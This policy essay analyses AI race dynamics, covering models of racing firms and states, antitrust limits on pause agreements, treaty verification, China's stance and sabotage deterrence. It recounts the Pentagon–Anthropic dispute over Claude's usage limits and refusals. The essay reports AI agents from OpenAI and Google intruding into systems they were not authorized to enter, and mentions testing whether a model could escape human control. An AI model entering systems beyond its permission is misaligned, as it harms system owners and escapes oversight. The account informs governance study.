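If competition makes companies reckless, having fewer of them might help. In Gan's main case, the risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing companies, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. With each additional company, every competitor has one more rival to win the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the total hazard. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same conclusion. When they divide a fixed pool of resources among more companies, the companies spend more of it on speed.

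Neither result is enough to justify mergers, because the models leave out high prices and the dangers of concentrating power in one developer. Gan's result also depends partly on the assumption that total hazard at a given speed is the same however many companies there are. When he instead holds the danger from each company's system constant, companies may race less hard when there are more of them, although total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

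Limits on computing power have less predictable effects. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when there are many companies, but can make it safer when there are few, because each company can do more safety research without falling behind. A cap on computing power might therefore delay AGI but make it less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

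The researchers also see a case for a public project that puts safety before speed. It could develop AGI more carefully and encourage private rivals to be more cautious. A national crash programme could have the opposite effect.

### Whether competition law allows an agreement on pace

The most direct solution would be for the companies to agree on a common speed, but American competition law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Lawfare explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal and weigh the benefits and harms to competition of most others, and it describes a coordinated pause as a hard case. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) also warns that the law might prevent one. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that opponents could portray such an agreement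 as a pact between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies agree to do. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the developers had put themselves in a difficult position by asking to slow down, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He said they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law protects limits that are secondary to a legitimate joint project.

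Joint safety standards are risky if they stop companies from doing better. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner emissions technology and then agreed not to exceed the legal requirements. An agreement on AI safety would be easier to defend if it set a minimum and left companies free to do more.

In September 2026 Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The antitrust waiver would let rivals discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both new regulations and an exemption.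 Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules. By 7 October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Companies don't need such an exemption for much of their safety work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so. A 2014 statement by federal regulators supports exchanging technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A company could ask the Justice Department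 for its view of a specific plan in advance. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern.

Legal uncertainty can prevent even lawful cooperation. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the Biden administration withdrew the government's general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and that regulators had issued no replacement by July 2026. Just Security reports that company lawyers find the law too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts at other developers about security problems. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats some joint research and standard-setting more favourably, but Holland & Knight consider its protection only partial.

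Companies can also slow down without making an agreement. American courts do not treat it as illegal in itself for a company to watch its rivals and independently make a similar choice. The cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's model could work this way, since each company only has to see the other's pace and respond. A public offer to slow down if others do the same is riskier, because regulators may see it as an invitation to collude. A speed limit set by Congress would avoid this risk, since companies that obey the same law have not agreed with one another to slow down.

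## Whether a rival state would keep to an agreement

If Congress limited how fast companies could develop AI, the limit would bind every American developer but no Chinese one. Opponents of restraint, including President Trump, conclude that slowing down would let a rival take the lead. Supporters of an agreement reply that both countries would gain by slowing down together, and that each could check what the other was doing. Many on both sides accept that a long slowdown by one country alone is risky, but they disagree about whether a government could catch its rival cheating soon enough to respond.

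### A model with two countries

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) extends his model of competing companies to a leading country and a follower six months behind. The takeoff period again lasts 18 months at full speed, and by its end AI surpasses human scientists. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's work (diffusion).

Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because it has less left to learn from the leader. In an invented example, the follower is 40 units behind, and each month it gains one unit through its own research and a tenth of the remaining gap through diffusion. At its initial pace of five units a month, it is eight months behind. But if the leader halts, the follower needs about 16 months to catch up, because it must cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. In Gan's main case, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of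 the follower's initial progress, and a leader with a six-month lead can halt for 12 months before the follower catches up.

| What the countries do | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

Over 12 months, an agreement lowers the risk by only two percentage points more than a pause by the leader alone. However, it allows the pause to continue, giving safety research more time, without the follower overtaking the leader. These figures depend on the first country to finish also removing the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by intervening against it. If the follower also finishes its AI, a joint pause of 24 months still leaves a 79 per cent risk. In that case, a pause achieves little unless the follower's safety research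 improves too.

A country that restrains only its own developers can increase the total risk. The common rule that worked best for three companies would let a foreign rival overtake after about 13.6 months. A ceiling on the monthly risk from the leader's systems raises the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. A rule that makes researchers work with older models, similar to the waiting period Amodei proposes, raises it to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the rival reaches the same level with less safety knowledge. Devoting 5 per cent of computing power to capability research and 25 per cent to safety throughout lowers the risk to 41 per cent.

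### When cheating pays

Gan then asks whether two governments would keep a promise to pause. In his invented example, surviving is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth 4. The two share control equally unless one gets ahead in secret. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. After development costs, each country's expected value is as follows.

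| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. With monitoring, a government that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme, which reduces the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 per cent, because its expected payoff (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2) is then roughly 2.5, the same as the payoff from a joint pause.

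Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they aren't certain to find it. But with a 32 per cent chance of detection, a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. A country that believed one secret project could cause a catastrophe would want detection to be much more likely.

Inspectors also have to find a secret programme before the follower catches up. If the follower starts cheating when the pause begins, they have 12 months. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a programme that starts later runs faster. The time available falls to 8.6 months if the cheating starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two, although neither country's known capability has changed. Keeping the same chance of discovery therefore requires more intensive and more expensive monitoring.

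In the main example, the cost of enough monitoring equals the whole gain from cooperation (2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5) when the window shrinks to 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The countries reach it 18.9 months into the pause, and after that both would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
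| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the model covers |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

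A follower with as much computing power as the leader does not depend on diffusion for its speed. It closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries have equal capability, one that cheats takes the lead immediately. An agreement can then hold only if a short lead is not decisive, which in this example means a lead of less than 6.9 months.

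Measures that slow a follower can therefore make an agreement easier to keep, as well as helping the leader to win a race. Halving the rate of diffusion, for example by protecting research methods from theft, lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months. But a follower that expects to lose a race has less to gain from keeping the peace if the agreement gives it a smaller share. If the leader's share of strategic control rises from 50 to 55 per cent, the last month in which an agreement is workable moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

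In the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which Gan uses as a test case, the United States and China make an agreement in 2029 and pause from 2035 to 2040. A five-year pause is far longer than most of his examples allow. But Gan takes the growth of computing power as given, and the window would shrink more slowly if an agreement also limited chip production.

The direction of these effects is more reliable than the dates, which depend on values Gan chose. When he uses his scenario's 80 per cent risk of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart deters nobody at first. Safety research makes a restart less dangerous, but the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost immediately.

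In the model, being overtaken also counts as a serious loss in itself. In the main scenario, a follower that cheats from the start passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. The follower gains only if it can use its temporary lead. Gan leaves out false alarms, which could lead a government to restart for no reason. Even when an agreement can hold, both countries may race because each expects the other to.

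### What inspectors would have to check

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes checks for an agreement that bans training runs above a set amount of computing. States would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the limit less effective.

| What inspectors check | How | Can it work now? |
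|---|---|---|
| New chips | Follow them from the few factories that make them | Largely, while production stays concentrated |
| Existing chips and data centres | Inspections, satellite images, power supplies and sales records | For many large sites, if governments allow access |
| Location of individual chips | Tamper-resistant devices that report where a chip is | Proposed for future chips |
| Training runs | Hardware that distinguishes training from everyday use | Prototypes only |
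| Chips that are switched off | Inspectors confirm that they have no power | Yes, but nobody can use the chips |
| Research | Track leading researchers and interview them regularly | Proposed |
| Deletion of a dangerous model | No reliable method | No |

Large data centres are the easiest target for inspection because they hold most of the world's AI computing power. Smuggled chips may leave no records, and governments may refuse to open military sites. Finding most of a country's chips may not be enough, because a fairly small hidden programme could matter. In Gan's main case, the follower's own research produces as much as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would, and the rest of its progress comes from diffusion.

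Monitoring training is harder than counting chips. A country would want to keep using existing models in hospitals and offices, so inspectors would need to distinguish that work from a forbidden training run without reading the country's secrets. Barnett says the present devices would have to be hardened against attack by a state. Developers might also split one large training run among many small sites. Until monitoring improves, governments that want high confidence in compliance could switch off the chips, but they would lose the chips' economic benefit.

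Better methods would also weaken the limit, because the computing needed for a given ability falls by an estimated factor of three to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 10^25 within about two years to stop the same models, and at the faster rate within about seven months. Barnett therefore thinks a pause of more than a few months would require some restrictions on research. Few people can advance the frontier, so a rival might notice if they disappeared into a secret programme, but interviews with researchers would reveal much less once AI could do the research itself.

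An agreement would be easiest to enforce before anyone trained a dangerous model, because training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few can run the finished model. The parameters of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Because copies are so easy to hide and training itself creates many of them, a government that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it.

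Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, object that inspections would expose industrial and military secrets. They argue that nuclear inspections were easier to accept because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's conventional forces. The objection applies most strongly to examining models and research. Counting chips or confirming that they are switched off reveals less, though a visit to a military data centre would still be sensitive.

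Barnett's main precedent is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He concedes that today's leaders are unlikely to allow anything similar for AI unless they come to see it as necessary to avoid a catastrophe. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, so a government that also feared losing secrets would abandon the agreement earlier than the dates he gives.

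### Whether China is racing towards superintelligence

China has more to gain from an agreement if its government fears losing control of AI, and less if it expects superintelligence to bring it dominance. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led the World Internet Conference report and calls the claim that China is in such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also suspect that some technology companies exaggerate the threat for their own benefit.

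A lack of public evidence is weak proof that a government has no secret programme, because a government with one would try to hide it. Rendall and colleagues also point to an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

China's official statements can be read in more than one way. The 2017 plan to lead the world in AI innovation shows that the state wants to compete, but does not set a goal of building superintelligence. The government has since given more attention to safety. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) reports that Beijing's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, adds loss of control to its list of risks. China's account of the November summit said AI should remain "always under human control". But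 Thorbecke also notes that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering.

The figures Abiri collected on private investment and computing power suggest that China is not racing as hard as the United States, but the investment figures leave out spending by the Chinese state. The figures could also reflect a lack of means, because American export controls have limited the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

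Chinese companies were slow to publish evidence about safety. One analysis that Thorbecke cites found that developers had published a safety report with only 3.6 per cent of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Several companies then changed course:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including outside tests of frontier risks
- DeepSeek paid outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control
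- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before publishing its parameters in stages

Alibaba added safeguards to its newest model and kept a more powerful version closed. It may have done so for safety, for profit or for both. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that AI capable of improving itself will require international cooperation. His statement is encouraging for an agreement, but it also shows that a leading Chinese developer takes the prospect of such AI seriously. None of this limits how capable a company's next model may be.

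China's domestic rules are better evidence that the state can control companies than that it wants to slow them down. The 2023 rules exempt systems not offered to the public, so they would not apply to an advance made in secret. Officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, which could close this gap if it applies to models before release.

Thorbecke thinks the Communist Party's preoccupation with control gives it little reason to tolerate AI that acts on its own. But *Superintelligence Strategy* says AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government almost impossible to remove. A party that valued control might therefore want superintelligence very much, if it expected the system to obey.

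On balance, the evidence shows that China is competing hard in AI and growing more worried about its dangers. It neither shows nor rules out a crash programme for superintelligence. An agreement that relied on China's good intentions would therefore be risky. Gan's model requires less of both governments, because it assumes that each would cheat if it expected to get away with it.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

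*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes an alternative to trusting a rival's promise. Under what it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each state expects its rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, so it has little reason to start one.

One argument begins with AI that does all AI research by itself. If this made progress ten times faster, a country could gain a decade of advances in a year. That country might become able to disarm its rivals, and if it lost control of its AI, its rivals would suffer too. A state that was behind would have reason to intervene in either case.

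*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how an attacker could start quietly, with cyberattacks and tampering with models, and escalate to destroying data centres or chip supplies. If the threat of sabotage works, nobody has to carry it out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that the threat, unlike a race, also slows both countries. It needs no treaty, so it appeals to governments that cannot agree on inspections.

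Past sabotage of weapons programmes is a poor guide to peacetime sabotage between the United States and China. For example, the United States and Israel launched cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, the United States launched them on North Korea's, and the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's. Iran and North Korea were much weaker than the United States, and North Korea still went on to build nuclear weapons. Germany was already at war with the Allies.

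A threat to attack a rival over its AI research is harder to believe when the rival has nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They add that leaders might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The threat would then become credible only late, when there might be little time left to carry it out.

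Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) also requires each government to know how far its rival's AI project has got and to be able to stop it. Attacking too early may start a war over a harmless project, while waiting too long may let the project succeed. A government that doubts that its rival will allow inspections may not get good enough information from spies either.

Sabotage may also stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could help countries monitor their projects closely enough to prevent covert attacks. If cyberattacks failed too, only missiles would be left, and the threat would depend on a willingness to risk war. Security that keeps criminals from stealing a model can also make it harder for a rival to sabotage, so a measure that improves safety could weaken deterrence.

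States could deliberately leave their data centres vulnerable so that rivals feel able to stop a dangerous project. Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks this would be difficult for the United States because its AI industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies. He also warns that retaliation may not deter a small attack if the attacker expects to remain hidden. A country that is losing the race might accept equal damage to both sides because it has less to lose. This makes its threat of sabotage more believable but also makes an actual attack more likely.

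Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat physical attacks as a last resort, and a government could keep them in reserve while relying on an agreement. Barnett accepts that extreme violations might call for military force. In Gan's model, the only punishment for cheating is that the other country resumes its own development. Resuming development is safer than attacking a nuclear power, but the threat works only while the country making it can still catch up.

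## Who decides when a government and a company disagree

An agreement between two states works only if each government can make its own AI companies keep to it. State-centred analysts assume that governments can do this, while firm-centred analysts expect them mostly to react to what companies do. Both views fit cases where a government and a company want the same thing, so the bitter 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic is a better test.

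### What each account predicts

| Question | State-centred answer | Firm-centred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the decisive choice? | The government, because it can ban, buy or compel | The company, because it decides what to build and sell |
| Who holds the information? | The government, because it can demand what it needs | The company, which tells the government when it chooses |
| Who may impose risk on the public? | Elected officials, who answer to voters | The developer, within the law, because it knows its product best |
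| Can a company's interest stand for the nation's? | Only where the government agrees | Often, because a national lead consists of companies' products |

The best evidence for the state-centred account is that governments have kept profitable products off the market. The US government stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable within weeks of release. If this account is right, we would expect a company that defies its government to give in or lose business.

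The firm-centred account best explains events before a product reaches the market. Anthropic built Mythos and restricted it before officials had any procedure for such a model, and OpenAI halted its own training runs in August. If this account is right, governments will learn of dangers late and will struggle to get anything a company does not want to supply.

The party that wins a dispute is not necessarily the one that ought to decide it. An elected government can claim the consent of its voters, but not of people in other countries. A company can claim the consent of its customers, staff and shareholders, but most victims of a catastrophe would not belong to any of these groups. The company has a stronger claim to decide when it is refusing to create a risk. For example, a manufacturer that knows its engine fails at high altitude wrongs nobody by refusing to sell it for aircraft.

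### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic made a version for national security work, Claude Gov, with looser terms than its commercial product. Officials could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. The terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without human involvement. The defence department nevertheless gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

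In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract, so the demand also applied to Anthropic's competitors.

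The department's first argument, made by Hegseth, was that the president and the American people decide what the armed forces do, and that a supplier's terms of service must not limit them. The law already sets limits, and the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in a statement quoted by the radio station WFMD that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

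Even if the department wanted neither use, the two restrictions could still constrain it, because somebody has to judge borderline cases, such as how much surveillance counts as "mass". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception.

Officials also wanted to be sure the model would work. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. A commander cannot rely on a tool that might refuse a lawful task. The government's lawyers later added that, whatever the contract allowed, Anthropic could secretly train its own moral judgements into a future model.

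Anthropic based its case on what it knew about its product. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of records that it lacks the staff to read, but a model could read them all in a night. A promise to obey the law would then protect people much less than it used to.

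Anthropic denied that it wanted control over operations. Amodei said that military decisions belonged to the department, that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and that he would help officials switch suppliers if they wanted to. On this view, Anthropic was declining to sell something, as any business may.

Anthropic claimed to defend safety and the government claimed to defend the national interest, but each also appealed to the other's aim. President Trump said that the company's selfishness was putting American lives at risk. Amodei said that some uses of AI could undermine the democratic values that the military defends. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta later supported Anthropic in court, as part of a group of briefs that presented the company's position as good for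 America's lead in AI.

Both arguments have a weak point. Anthropic's refusal was harmless to the military only if another company sold a comparable model, since a sole supplier's refusal would come close to a veto. The department had worked under the same two restrictions for about two years without calling them a security risk, and it could have found a supplier that didn't impose them without punishing Anthropic.

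### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from sensitive defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

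Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. Government lawyers later retreated from this in court, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

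The boycott mattered much more than the lost contract. The contract's full value of $200 million was less than two days of Anthropic's revenue in 2026. But the company estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars that year, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. The government therefore had little influence as a customer. It pressured Anthropic through its power over other companies, which ordinary customers don't have.

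### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the law covers | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person might deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the technology |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
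| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and within weeks officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin thought that nobody who truly expected sabotage would have acted this way.

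Lin also found that the government should have heard Anthropic first, because the company could have corrected a basic mistake in the memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not reach, change or switch off a model once it was running on the department's systems. The department also tested each new version before using it. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier, but not to impose a government-wide ban and a boycott on a critic.

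The appeals court deferred more to the government from the start. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the judges refused to suspend the designation under Section 4713. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's access to AI during an active conflict.

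In September the majority upheld the designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depended on the company's actions, not its motives. They also decided that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing contract terms, not for its speech. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

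The rulings are legally compatible because only Section 3252 requires an adversary. They are harder to reconcile on motive, since Lin saw retaliation for speech while the majority saw a failed negotiation. Lin also considered the president's ban and the boycott, which went far beyond what a department needs to do to change suppliers.

The majority's reasoning could affect every frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* explains that the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, an openly declared safeguard can count as a supply chain risk if it might block a task the department considers lawful and necessary. Four days after the ruling, Trump and Amodei both signed the White House Accord, which commits companies to control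 their models' behaviour. The ruling and the accord are consistent only if officials distinguish safeguards against accidents from those against the government's orders.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could be used against any contractor. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted a rehearing because the full court had, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in work for the department.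 Other agencies can still use Anthropic's products.

### Who got their way

The department wanted Claude without the two restrictions and ended up removing Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep both the restrictions and its military customer, but kept only the restrictions. The state-centred account explains the exclusion, which a company could not prevent, and the firm-centred account explains why the department never obtained the product it had asked for.

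Competition between companies strengthened the government's bargaining position. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so the department had another supplier. It had less leverage when Anthropic offered a model that was harder to replace. In April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency began using that model, Mythos, even though the agency is part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic.

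Each side also lacked information that the other had. The department could test Claude but could not be sure what Anthropic had trained into it. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so it could not tell whether officials kept to the contract. The firm-centred account is correct that the developer understands the model best, but only the government knows what a model does on classified systems.

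The department had the more legitimate claim to decide how the military fights, and Anthropic to decide what it would sell. Neither claim settles how much surveillance Americans should live under. A limit set by contract can end when the department changes supplier, and a defence secretary can change one set by department policy. Congress could set a limit that bound the department whichever model it used, and voters could hold its members responsible for that limit.

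### An intrusion in Australia

The Pentagon knew what its dispute was about, but the Australian government was at first unaware of a breach in one of its own systems. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and the government heard about it on 10 September, so for between ten days and six weeks a foreign company knew more about the breach than the government did.

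This fits the firm-centred account well, as does Google's failure to acknowledge Gemini's intrusions until a newspaper asked about them. A company may need time to confirm what its agent did and whose system it entered, so the Australian delay does not prove bad faith. But OpenAI still decided how long Australians would remain unaware of a risk to them. They had not elected the American government either, so the claim that elected officials may accept risks on the public's behalf does not apply to them.

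A defender of the state-centred account can reply that companies control such information only because governments let them. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied to this case, it would have required a report by 3 September at the latest. California's 15-day limit might not have forced an earlier report, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. Both laws require reports to the state's own officials, so Australia would need a similar law or an agreement with the United States to receive such reports.

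Even a perfect reporting law would close only part of the gap, because the deadline starts when the company discovers the incident, and OpenAI didn't discover this one until August. To learn of such intrusions sooner, a government would have to watch its own systems more closely or make developers monitor their agents better.

### When companies speak for the nation

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, argues that AI companies benefit from merging their commercial goals with national ones. If the country must beat China and needs these companies to do it, their growth becomes a public goal. They can ask for subsidies and contracts, and present any rule that slows them as a danger to the nation. Eventually they may seem too strategically important for a government to let fail. Unlike regulatory capture, this strategy mainly helps companies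 avoid rules altogether.

AI Now's evidence is largely about timing. Opponents of regulation cited the supposed arms race to argue against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust bills and an AI accountability bill. OpenAI presented wider rights to train on copyrighted work as a matter of national security. Companies that had avoided military work also became more open to it. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, Meta offered its Llama models for national security work that November, and Google lifted its ban on AI for weapons in February 2025. Abiri adds that politicians also benefit, because a race gives them a simple story to tell.

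This shows that companies appeal to the national interest when it suits them, but it doesn't show that they are always wrong to do so. A company's goals and its country's sometimes coincide. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, then committed resources to securing critical software, at no charge to national security customers. The company gained goodwill and perhaps future customers, and the country gained safer software.

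Cases where company and government interests conflict are more informative. AI Now concedes that the race with China has hurt some companies, because chip controls closed a large market to Nvidia and angered Oracle. Nvidia opposed the controls and promoted "sovereign AI", its term for countries building AI with domestic resources, which would give it more governments to sell to. It did not accept Washington's view of the national interest when the resulting controls reduced its sales. Anthropic also did not accept Washington's view, but it was defending restrictions that put its own revenue at risk.

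Anthropic's experience also shows a risk that AI Now's argument omits. A company that calls its product vital to national security gives officials a reason to demand control of it, up to nationalization. Amodei had warned of authoritarian governments gaining military dominance through AI and urged faster American progress, so his company should have been among the safest if merging the two goals reliably brought official support. Opponents can also use a company's warnings against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a group aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI in support of the Pentagon.

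### Mutual dependence

Neither account explains every case.

| Case | Who had the decisive say | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exports to China | Governments | Washington can refuse a licence, and Beijing can discourage buyers |
| Withdrawal and return of Fable | Government, then both | Officials could bar the model, but needed Anthropic to improve its safeguards |
| Anthropic's training delay | Company | No law required it or set its length |
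| Military use of Claude | Both | The department could exclude Claude but did not obtain it without restrictions |
| Australian intrusion | Company | OpenAI knew about it first |

A mixed account, in which each side depends on the other, fits these cases better. Governments need companies for models, technical knowledge and reports of accidents, while companies need governments for export licences, protection against foreign spies and courts that will enforce their rights. Each can hurt the other by withholding what it provides, so the outcome depends largely on which can manage longer without the other. This also explains why the same administration could blacklist Anthropic in March and discuss working with it in April.

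Governments are most likely to get their way in these disagreements when they want to stop something, such as a sale or a release. They have less success when they need a company to act, such as by changing a model or reporting an accident. Governments will probably lose influence if one developer moves far ahead of the rest, because officials could no longer turn to a competitor, and gain influence if they hire more testers and pass reporting laws.

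The Defense Production Act could upset this pattern because it lets the government compel companies. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic but did not, so nobody knows whether courts would let the government force a developer to supply a model without its safeguards. Even if they allowed it, removing refusals from Claude could mean training a new model, and the department would need Anthropic's engineers to do the work.
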